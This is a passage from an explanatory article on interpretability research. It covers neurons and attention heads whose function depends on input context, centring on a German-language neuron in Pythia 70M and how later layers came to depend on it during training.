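# Neurons and attention heads whose function changes with the input context

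## What does it mean for a component's function to depend on context?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. It computes these probabilities with many small components of two kinds, neurons and attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output from its internal workings, have put much effort into working out what individual components do. Some components do the same thing on all text, but the function of others depends on context, meaning the text before and at the position where the component acts, including its language, subject and format. For example, one neuron in a small model matters in German and hardly at all in English, and one head in a commercial model links the pieces of split words in one passage and compares line breaks in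 another. Most of the documented cases come from small or older models. Anyone who studies a component on one kind of text and then edits or monitors a model through it is assuming that it behaves the same way on other text.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in a way that much later work has adopted. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative. After the last layer, an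 unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Neurons sit in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Write $s$ for the residual stream at the current position. A neuron has a vector of input weights $u$, a nonlinear function $\varphi$ that sends most negative numbers to zero or close to it, and a vector of output weights $w$:

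$$a = \varphi(u \cdot s), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of attempts to describe in words how such components work, count a neuron as having fired when $a$ is positive. The direction $w$ is fixed, so the text can change only how far the neuron pushes the stream along $w$.

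An attention head moves information from one position to another, and its weights divide into two parts. The QK circuit compares the current position $i$ with each position $j$ up to and including it, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The OV circuit fixes what the head copies from each position it attends to:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(s_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, s_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, s_j$$

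Elhage and colleagues point out that if one records a head's attention weights and freezes them, the rest of the head is a linear map. The weights add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. A head with little to contribute may put nearly all its attention on an uninformative token, and researchers then call it dormant.

Induction is a standard example of how the two circuits work together. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes this in terms of features, which are directions in the model's activations that each represent one property of the input. The QK circuit matches the feature "the current token is X" to positions with the feature "the previous token was X". The OV circuit then converts the feature for the token at that position into a feature that raises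 the probability of predicting that token.

### Measuring a component's effect

The usual yardstick is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. To find out what a component $c$ contributes on an input $x$, a researcher runs the model once intact and once with $c$'s activation replaced by a stand-in value. The replacement is an ablation, and the difference in loss is the component's effect:

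$$E(c, x) = L_{c\ \text{ablated}}(x) - L(x)$$

The value is positive when $c$ helps the model predict $x$ and negative when the model predicts $x$ better without it. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the same kind of difference, computed over a whole dataset, as an ablation score. A dataset average can be badly misleading for a component that acts in only a few texts.

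The replacement value is usually zero or the component's mean activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the mean slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. But the mean depends on which texts are averaged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across those texts and preserves whatever is constant. The choice of texts can therefore determine the measured effect of a context-dependent component. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 throughout German text and about 0 elsewhere. If it is replaced with its mean over German texts, later layers still receive about 3, so the measured effect on German is close to zero. Its mean over mostly English text is near zero, so substituting that value shows the neuron's full effect on German.

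$E(c, x)$ is what McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call a total effect in *The Hydra Effect*, except that they measure the change in a logit instead of the loss. They distinguish two routes by which a component affects the output. Its direct effect is the change in output when the component's activation changes and every other component keeps the value it had in the intact run. Its indirect effect passes through later layers. Direct logit attribution is a quicker way to calculate the direct effect. It multiplies what the component wrote by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens' logits the component raises or lowers. The result matches the direct effect of zero-ablating the component in size, as long as the scale factor in the model's final normalisation step stays fixed. All these effects are defined for a particular prompt, so an effect belongs to a component together with an input.

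The two routes can give very different results. McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport. They expected each ablation to lower the favoured token's logit by at least as much as direct logit attribution suggested, because it should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. Later attention layers increased their contribution, later MLP layers suppressed the token less, and at middle depths these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The experiment ablated whole layers, and a single head may not behave the same way. Still, a small $E(c, x)$ has at least two possible explanations: $c$ was inactive on $x$, or later components compensated for its ablation.

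### What a context-free description claims

A context-free description of what a component does is meant to hold for every input. Most work on neurons uses descriptions of this kind. Feldhus and Kopf note that the common methods assign one description to each neuron, typically by showing a language model the passages that activate the neuron most and asking what they share. Bills and colleagues (2023) established this approach. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then tested whether a model could predict each neuron's activations from its description. Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher, where the maximum is 1. That result is old, and a low score could mean that the description is poor, that the predicting model is poor, or that the neuron has no short description.

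A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things or has several unrelated functions, and monosemantic if it has a single function. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so one neuron helps represent several of them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observe in *HeadVis* that a neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish its meanings. An attention head can write in many directions and keep unrelated outputs distinguishable on its own, so it can be polysemantic without superposition.

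A component's weights are the same for every text, so in the mathematical sense it computes one fixed function. The weights are a complete, context-free description of that function, but a useless one for most purposes. A short description can also be context-free, even if it mentions context. For example, "fires in German text and makes German continuations more likely" is a single claim about all inputs. Disagreement about whether a component's function depends on context is therefore about whether one short description of its role predicts what it will do on text that nobody consulted when writing the description.

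### Three kinds of context dependence

In the simplest case, a component's activation varies with the context. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports a head in GPT-2 that is active when the model predicts "as" in phrases like "as early as" but inactive for other uses of the word. The context can also be much broader than a phrase. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. Together, these heads provide a rough linear summary of the surrounding text, and the activations of some neurons in the same layer follow interpretable properties of that text.

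A component can also do the same thing in two contexts while later components use its output in only one, or more in one than in the other. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Their prompts state which connections in a small network are present and ask whether two particular connections both are. The first connection is absent in every test prompt, so the right answer is always "false". The second is present in half the prompts, where adding the first would change the answer to "true", and absent in the other half, where adding the first would make no difference. The researchers took the change in an early head's output that normally goes with the first connection being present, added that same change in both kinds of prompt, and measured how far a later head's output moved. The mean squared response was 1.40 times as large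 in Gemma-2-9B, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen3-14B, when the first connection could affect the answer. This shows that an identical output can have a moderately larger effect on a later component in one context than in another, though the setting was deliberately artificial, as both models had extra training on such graph tasks and the researchers imposed the change themselves.

A component can also perform different operations in different contexts. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, according to earlier work, compares one line break with the previous one as part of computing the width of a line. The head also connects the parts of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It does the same with long words that are split into several tokens. The activations for the three behaviours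 fall into separate clusters, which makes the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not yet run the stricter test of replacing it with three simpler heads that jointly reproduce its output.

One component can show more than one kind of context dependence. Mohapatra and Bassett also edited an early activation, this time without extra training, so that the model answered a different question from the one in the prompt. In the same later head, the share of the response due to the newly relevant fact rose by 97.1 percentage points in Gemma and 91.8 in Qwen. The selected heads' influence on later computation also changed.

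### When variation amounts to a change of function

Every neuron responds to some inputs and not to others, which is the purpose of its nonlinear function. A varying activation therefore doesn't show by itself that a neuron's function has changed. For example, a neuron that fires on dates has the same function in a paragraph without dates, where it is inactive.

A varying $E(c, x)$ is not much better evidence that a component's function depends on context. Suppose a neuron always raises the logit of "the", and ablating it lowers the probability of "the" from 0.5 to 0.4. Where "the" is the right next token, the effect is +0.22 nats. Where the right token is another word, whose probability rises from 0.25 to 0.30 under ablation, the effect is −0.18 nats. The sign flips although the neuron does the same thing in both cases. The size of the effect can mislead too. An ablation that lowers the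 right token's logit by 1 reduces its log-probability by 0.62 nats if its probability was 0.5, but by only 0.02 nats if it was 0.99.

Showing that a component's function changes requires a comparison that holds something fixed. To show that later components use an output selectively, a study has to keep the output the same in both contexts and find that the response differs. The study also needs a control, because a context might make the later components more sensitive to any disturbance. Mohapatra and Bassett compare their displacement with others of equal size whose entries they shuffled or whose signs they flipped at random. To show that a head performs several operations, a study has to show that no single short account covers them. This is harder, because there may always be a more general account that no one has found yet.

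Context gating means that a component's effect depends on whether a certain kind of context is present. For example, the model completes certain German word sequences well only while the German neuron is active. Ablating this neuron should then hurt the model's performance on those sequences and have little effect in English, even where the same tokens appear in both. This is a stronger claim than that the neuron detects German, which requires only that its activation follow the context.

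Similar effects across tasks also don't show that a component has a single role. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the attention heads and whole MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. With one selection method, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the sets for other tasks; with another method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much the same components therefore matter for every task, which would be true whether each did one general job or a different job for each task. To find out which, Li and Subramani had to examine the shared components of one model, Llama-3.2-3B, individually. Most were MLP layers, and the few heads among them had general-purpose roles.

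## How does one neuron switch on German word sequences in a small model?

The best-documented case of context gating is a neuron in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The neuron is active in German text, where it directly raises the probability of common German tokens. Later layers also depend on it to complete certain German word sequences. Early in training, the model completed the same sequences almost as well while hardly using the neuron.

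### Neurons that mark the language of a text

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that track a recognisable property of the text. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the property from the activations of only a few neurons. When a probe succeeds with just one neuron, that neuron alone carries most of the information about the property.

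Gurnee and colleagues looked for language neurons using proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and tested whether they could identify the passage's language from the average. An average can't distinguish a neuron that fires on every French token from one that fires strongly but only on French nouns, so they also recorded the activations token by token. Some neurons, which they call context neurons, were active almost exclusively in one language and on most of its tokens. They found similar neurons for programming languages and for types of document, such as patents.

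A context neuron can help a model interpret tokens that mean different things in different contexts. For example, "die" is a verb in English and an article in German, and many programming languages have a "return" keyword. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on "return" only in Go code.

Ablation showed that the models use these neurons. When the researchers set the French neuron in Pythia 70M to zero, the loss rose by 8% on average on French passages and barely changed on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding rise was only 0.2%. Larger models therefore have language neurons too, but ablating one raises the loss much less in a model with 524,288 neurons than in one with 12,288.

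Gurnee and colleagues say that context neurons seem monosemantic, but that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and a neuron could respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would miss it. Their experiments also did not show what later layers do with the information that a text is in French or German.

### Finding and ablating the German neuron

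Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied that question for German in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They used only Pythia 70M and, again, European Parliament text. For every neuron, they collected 10,000 activations from German text and 10,000 from English. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of these and tested it on the remaining 4,000. A probe with a single input is effectively a threshold that classifies activations on one side as German and the rest as English.

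They scored each probe with the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of tokens labelled German that really are German) and recall $R$ (the share of German tokens that the probe labels German):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best neuron, neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669), scored 0.97. A probe that labelled every token German would score 0.67 on this evenly divided data. Layers are numbered from zero, so L3N669 is in the fourth of six layers, and only the last two can respond to it.

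The test compares German only with English, so a neuron that fired on every language except English would score as well as one that fired only on German. This is less of a concern for the German neuron because Gurnee and colleagues had compared each language with eight others. Their caution that a probe may pick up more than language still applies, because parliamentary speeches resemble each other in style and subject.

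Quirke and colleagues ablated L3N669 by fixing its activation at its mean over English text. This raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10%. If the average loss were 3 nats, a 10% increase would multiply the typical probability of the right token by about 0.74.

### Separating the direct effect from the indirect effect

Part of this damage comes from the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and part comes from the last two layers, which receive an altered input. Quirke and colleagues separated the two by combining activations from different runs of the model, as McGrath and colleagues had done:

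1. Run the model intact on a passage and save the activations of every component after L3N669.
2. Run it again with L3N669 fixed at its English mean, but force the later components to keep the values saved in step 1. The later layers cannot react, so the rise in loss is the direct effect.
3. Run it with L3N669 fixed at its English mean and let the later components react. Save their new activations.
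4. Run it with L3N669 at its normal value, but force the later components to take the values saved in step 3. The neuron's own contribution to the logits is intact, so the rise in loss is the indirect effect.

In symbols, let $a$ be the neuron's normal activation, $\bar a$ its mean on English text, $z(a)$ the activations of the later components when the neuron has the value $a$, and $L$ the loss. Then

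$$\text{direct} = L(\bar a, z(a)) - L(a, z(a)), \qquad \text{indirect} = L(a, z(\bar a)) - L(a, z(a))$$

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because the loss is not linear in the logits. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible and that the correct one leads by 3 logits. The neuron contributes 1 of these directly and 2 through later layers. Removing only the direct contribution raises the loss by 0.08 nats, and removing only the indirect contribution raises it by 0.26 nats, but ablating the neuron fully raises it by 0.64 nats.

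On ordinary German text, both effects were large. Quirke and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find out which tokens the direct effect boosts. They compared 188 tokens that are frequent in German but not in English with 188 that are frequent in English but not in German. The neuron boosts the German tokens strongly and the English ones hardly at all. This calculation uses only the weights, so this part of the neuron's function has a short description that doesn't depend on context: the more active the neuron is, the more it boosts common German tokens.

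### German trigrams that depend on the neuron

The indirect effect is harder to describe because it includes everything the last two layers do with the neuron's output. Quirke and colleagues traced part of it to contextual n-grams, which are short token sequences that the model completes well only when the matching context neuron is active. They focused on trigrams, which are three tokens long. As an invented example, a tokenizer might split *Vorschlag* ("proposal") into "Vors", "chl" and "ag". A model that has learned the word can predict "ag" from the first two tokens.

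The researchers searched German text for trigrams whose final token the intact model predicted well. Ablating L3N669 also had to increase the loss greatly, and the indirect effect had to be greater than the direct effect. A real passage may contain other clues to the final token, so they also tested each candidate trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. Such a prompt is recognisably German but has no meaning that could help with the prediction. The final set contained 189 trigrams.

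On these trigrams, ablating L3N669 raised the loss by more than 100%. Since the loss is a logarithm, doubling it squares the probability of the right token, which would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, or from 0.9 to 0.81. The search favoured trigrams with a low starting loss, where even a small absolute increase is a large percentage. In their abstract, Quirke and colleagues write that the neurons for German n-grams "only activate if the German neuron is active". The doubled loss is evidence of strong dependence, but it doesn't show that the model fails completely without L3N669.

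### A unit that needs two inputs

A simple unit illustrates how such a dependence can work. Let $t = 1$ if the opening tokens of a certain German trigram have just appeared, and $t = 0$ otherwise. Let $g = 1$ if the German neuron is on, and $g = 0$ if it is off. The unit computes

$$f(t, g) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t + g - 1.5)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output raises the logit of the token that completes the trigram.

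| Trigram opening ($t$) | German neuron ($g$) | $t + g - 1.5$ | Output | Output with $g$ ablated to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ablating the German neuron changes the unit's output only when the trigram opening appears in German text. Elsewhere in German text, the neuron may still affect the model's output directly or through other units, but it does not affect this one. A researcher who tested the unit only on German text would see it respond every time the trigram opening appeared, and would naturally describe it as detecting those tokens. That description would be wrong, because the unit does not respond to the same tokens in English.

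Gurnee and colleagues propose a similar unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, to detect when two features are both present. With a threshold of 1, one input at full strength brings the unit exactly to the point of firing, so any noise may make it fire, while the threshold of 1.5 leaves a margin.

The trigrams might also depend on L3N669 without a gate, if later layers raise the logits of German tokens in general whenever the neuron is on. In the invented example, English words can also contain "chl", so a general preference for German would help "ag" to beat the English alternatives. Ablating the neuron would then increase the loss on the trigram without switching off a trigram detector. With a gate, the neuron's indirect effect on the logit of "ag" should be much larger after the trigram's opening than elsewhere in German text, whereas with a general preference it should be about the same in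 both places. Quirke and colleagues report the trigram results as losses, which cannot fully separate these possibilities.

### How the dependence developed during training

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, saved each model's weights at 154 checkpoints during training, according to the *pythia 70m* model card. Eleven checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, and the others follow every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Quirke and colleagues give only checkpoint numbers, so the steps in this table assume that their count starts at zero and includes every checkpoint.

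| Checkpoint | Training step | What Quirke and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all of the trigrams, and most German context neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.90 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97; before this point, ablating it has a negligible effect on the trigrams |
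| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

At checkpoint 20, the model could already detect German and complete the trigrams, but completing them hardly depended on the German neuron. That dependence grew slowly over the rest of training, so "detects these tokens" would have described the trigram circuit fairly accurately at checkpoint 20 but poorly at the end.

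The early growth fits a broader pattern in which models learn simple statistics of their training text first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models throughout training on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The models' loss on this text fell early in training, then rose as they began to rely on more complex patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) builds on evidence that models overfit to longer and longer n-grams as training continues. A neuron that boosts common German tokens and a circuit that completes a common trigram are both useful from the start.

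Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit. A circuit is a group of connected components or features that carries out a computation, and a second-order circuit is made of parts that already existed and had their own uses. In an earlier workshop abstract for *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, they used the term "hierarchical feature" and reported that the context neuron's own circuit also formed gradually. In the full paper, they place most of that circuit's development in the rapid change around checkpoint 10 and describe only the connection as gradual.

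Other circuits also form in stages. According to *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), parts of a circuit form early when they are useful independently. Both parts of the German circuit are. With the German trigrams, the ability appeared before the connection, but the order can differ. In a small model examined in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the connection between the attention heads of an induction circuit began to strengthen at around step 2,000, while most of the change in the behavioural measures of induction came after step 8,500.

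### The context neurons that disappeared

L3N669 was one of many German context neurons early in training. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most of them appeared around checkpoint 10 and lost this ability by about checkpoint 15. Ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss. The researchers do not know why the model learned so many neurons that it barely used.

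Redundancy might explain the small effects. If two hundred neurons carry the same information, removing one has little effect, and only ablating many of them together would show whether the model relied on the group. Redundancy could also make L3N669 look unimportant early in training, while other neurons still tracked German. But the timing suggests that redundancy is not the full explanation. Most of the other neurons had stopped tracking German by checkpoint 15, yet ablating L3N669 at checkpoint 20 still raised the loss by only 0.4%, and the effect kept growing long afterwards.

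Quirke and colleagues point to a similar pattern in image classifiers, where Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found neurons that respond to a single class of image, form early in training and later fade. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) reports that early layers of language models partly lose information about a text's language during training. This may be a parallel, but it concerns whole layers, so it doesn't explain what happened to these individual neurons.

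### Why did the model connect the two parts?

The model came to depend on L3N669 to predict the trigrams without getting noticeably better at predicting them, although a new circuit would be expected to improve predictions. The loss on the trigrams levelled off soon after checkpoint 10 and improved only marginally afterwards. Over the same period, the effect of ablating L3N669 grew from almost nothing to a doubling of the loss.

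A variant of the unit above shows how this is possible. Let $k$ be the strength of the gate:

$$f_k(t, g) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t + k g - 0.5 - k)$$

At $k = 0$ the unit ignores the German neuron, and at $k = 1$ it is the same as the original unit. For every $k$, the output is 0.5 when the trigram opening appears in German text. If $g$ is ablated to zero, however, the output is 0.5 at $k = 0$, 0.3 at $k = 0.2$, and 0 once $k$ reaches 0.5. The unit's dependence on the German neuron can therefore grow without changing the model's predictions on German trigrams, so those trigrams provide no reason for $k$ to increase. If the real circuit resembles this one, the gate must have formed because of other text or a side effect of the training procedure.

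#### The interference hypothesis

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the gate reduces interference caused by superposition. Gurnee and colleagues explain that n-grams are particularly likely to share neurons because only one n-gram of a given length can end at any position, so a layer never has to represent two of them there at once. The layer can represent many more n-grams than it has neurons by giving each one its own combination of neurons. For example, no single neuron reliably identified "social security" in the 1-billion-parameter model, but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from other token combinations.

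Sharing neurons has a drawback, because each one also fires on unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and to part of "International Coven". When Gurnee and colleagues searched a much larger body of text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". An English phrase that activates several such neurons could look like a partial match for a German trigram.

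Suppose an English phrase produces a partial match of $t = 0.6$. The ungated unit, with $k = 0$, outputs 0.1, which makes a German fragment slightly more likely in an English sentence. With $k = 1$, the sum is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, so the unit outputs 0. The gate does not suppress partial matches within German, where $t = 0.6$ still produces an output of 0.1.

The hypothesis would explain why the trigram loss did not fall, because the benefit would appear mainly in text that isn't German, and the trigram prompts are all German. Quirke and colleagues measured the loss on English text, but a small benefit there would be hard to detect while the model was also learning many other things.

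They offer the hypothesis as speculation and do not test it. A direct test would hold L3N669 at its typical German value while the model reads English. If the gate prevents false matches, the German trigram circuits should then respond to English phrases. An increase in English loss would not settle the matter, because the neuron's direct effect would also increase it by favouring German tokens. The researchers would need to isolate the indirect effect and check which fragments it favours. They could also look for false matches in English at each checkpoint, since these should become rarer as the gate develops.

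Comparing models of different sizes provides only weak evidence, because the fall in the French neuron's ablation effect from 8% to 0.2% has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may have less need to share neurons, and therefore less need for gates, or they may have several neurons that perform the same function.

#### Sudden and gradual learning

The German circuit formed gradually and brought no visible improvement in the loss, which fits poorly with the quantization model of neural scaling. Under this theory, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model learns each basic ability in a short burst, and an ability that seems to improve gradually is a collection of smaller ones learned at different times.

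Quirke and colleagues do not claim a refutation. They suggest that a circuit that only reorganises existing mechanisms may develop differently from one that lowers the loss. The data are also consistent with many small bursts. A summary curve for 189 trigrams can rise smoothly even if each trigram abruptly comes to depend on the German neuron, as long as this happens at different times for different trigrams. Plotting the trigrams separately would show whether it did.

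The rapid change around checkpoint 10 may result partly from the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. In Pythia, the learning rate rises linearly from zero over a warm-up period of about 1,430 steps. Learning is very slow at first and then accelerates, so many abilities may appear together simply because the steps have become large enough. This would explain why the model improved on English, German and the trigrams at the same time. Quirke and colleagues consider this a plausible partial explanation, so they leave open whether the jump reveals anything about the circuits.

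Training the same model with a longer warm-up could settle this. If the jump moved, the learning rate would be the likely cause. Warm-up cannot easily explain the later growth of the connection, most of which happened tens of thousands of steps after the warm-up ended.

### How far the result extends

The figure of more than 100% applies to trigrams that Quirke and colleagues selected for depending on L3N669, and the researchers make no claim about German n-grams in general. They selected the trigrams using the trained model, so they would have missed any that depended on the neuron only earlier in training. The figures for ordinary German text avoid this selection problem and show the same slow rise, from 0.4% to over 10%, but they combine the direct and indirect effects. The researchers are also unsure whether the neuron contributes only to contextual n-gram circuits.

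The trigram detectors are less well understood than the German neuron. The abstract describes them as neurons in late layers, which suggests one neuron for each sequence, but in discussing related work Quirke and colleagues state that the contextual n-grams "are not aligned with the neuron basis". This means that the n-grams do not correspond to single neurons, and the model presumably represents each one with a combination of them. The unit in the table above is therefore best understood as a stand-in for such a combination. The paper does not list the neurons and weights that complete any particular trigram. Although the German neuron is close to monosemantic in what activates it, its indirect effect still varies with the most recent words.

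All of these results come from one of the smallest Pythia models, and nobody seems to have replicated them in another model by October 2026. A related later paper, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, examines how first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small come to reflect the surrounding text, but it does not test whether they gate n-grams. Retraining the same Pythia model from different random starting weights might not reproduce L3N669. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed in this way and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model.

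## Which other neurons act only in certain contexts?

L3N669 tracks German, but a neuron reads only the residual stream at its own position, so attention heads must bring it information about the rest of the text. Alex Gibson's *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* explains how they do this in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Other researchers have found neurons that attention heads activate in particular phrases, neurons whose output changes sign, and, in models with at least 7 billion parameters, groups of neurons that matter mainly for one language.

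### How a neuron reads the surrounding text

A first-layer head has only the tokens and their positions to work with, and Gibson separates the two. The positional factor $\text{pos}_i$ is the attention that position $i$ would receive if every token were the same. The content factor $c(x_i)$ adjusts this for the token $x_i$ at that position. The softmax then divides their product by a total, $D$:

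$$A_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i\, c(x_i)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_k \text{pos}_k\, c(x_k)$$

Gibson studied six heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of text and whose content factors vary little. The denominator $D$ complicates the analysis because it depends on every token, so one token's contribution depends on the others. In a broad head, however, $D$ is stable because it is an average over many tokens. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of $D$ would be roughly the variance of $c$ multiplied by $\sum_i \text{pos}_i^2$. For a head that divides its attention evenly over 200 tokens, this sum is 1/200, so the standard deviation of $D$ is about 7% of that of $c$. With only four tokens, it is 50%.

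Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson also measured $D$. It was moderately stable within each text and usually similar between texts. Gibson therefore took its value from a single "calibration text" and treated it as constant. Each earlier token then makes a fixed contribution to neuron $j$, which depends on what the six heads copy from that token and on the neuron's input weights. The part of the neuron's input that arrives through these heads is approximately

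$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot \text{contribution}[j, x_i]$$

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" make large positive contributions to its input, and "color", "center" and "gotten" make large negative ones. To see how the sum works, take the five earlier tokens "colour of the city centre", with invented weights of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. Suppose that "colour" contributes +8, "centre" +6 and the other words nothing. With American spelling, suppose that "color" contributes −7 and "center" −8. The two sums are

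$$0.1 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 6 = 2.6, \qquad 0.1 \times (-7) + 0.3 \times (-8) = -3.1$$

The first sum makes the neuron more likely to fire, and the second makes it less likely. In real text, the weight is spread across hundreds of tokens, so no single spelling determines whether the neuron fires.

Gibson selected more than 100 neurons that are sensitive to these heads. Most respond to a recognisable subject, such as astronomy, religion or programming. Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find a neuron from the weights without text that activates it. On 1,000 web texts, the approximate sums had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contributions and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The errors were larger on the Bible because some of the six heads favour very common words such as "the", and the Bible contains an unusual proportion of them. Programming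 code also shifts the denominators of some heads.

These results explain what makes the neurons fire, but Gibson did not ablate them to find out what the model uses them for. The method also doesn't carry over directly to L3N669, which is in a later layer of a model that encodes positions differently. Pythia and most newer models use rotary embeddings, which make a head's preference between two tokens depend on their positions. Gibson points out that such a head could even function differently for tokens at even and odd positions. A preliminary look at Pythia did not rule this out.

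### Heads that activate a neuron in certain phrases

The context can also be as narrow as a phrase. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez studied next-token neurons, each of which makes one token more likely whenever it fires because its output weights closely match that token's embedding. They asked which attention heads activate these neurons, and whether the same heads do so every time.

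In GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, the researchers took the 40 neurons with the closest match in each of the last five layers. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They cut words from the beginning of each prompt as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They measured each attention head's contribution by taking the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and counted the head as active if this score was more than two standard deviations above the mean for all heads.

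The researchers kept only heads that were active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts. For each head, GPT-4 compared the prompts where the head was active with those where it was inactive, and wrote an explanation of the difference. It then used the explanation to predict whether the head would be active on each of ten new prompts. The score is the average of GPT-4's accuracy when it predicted "active" and its accuracy when it predicted "inactive". Random guesses would score about 0.5 on average.

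Some explanations were clear. For example, the "as early as" head also activates the "as" neuron in "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" receives input from one head in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases such as "passport number". The neuron promotes "number" in both cases, but which head activates it depends on the phrase.

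However, the average score was only 0.575, so most explanations predicted little. GPT-4 did badly on heads that, like induction heads, were active when a phrase was repeated. Each of these prompts repeats a different phrase, so GPT-4 has no shared words to go on. The low average may therefore be partly due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer rather than to the heads.

Neo, Cohen and Barez also set individual heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive, a small but statistically significant difference. They suggest that other heads may respond to the same phrases or take over when that head is zeroed. The study used only the prompts that activate each neuron most, so it does not show which heads drive the neuron at moderate activations.

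### Gated neurons can reverse their output

Neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia push the residual stream almost entirely in one direction. Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons instead. Such a neuron has two vectors of input weights, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. With $x$ for the normalised residual stream, its activation is

$$a = \operatorname{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \operatorname{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

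and it adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The first factor acts as a gate that can be open or nearly closed. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. These values show the possible combinations:

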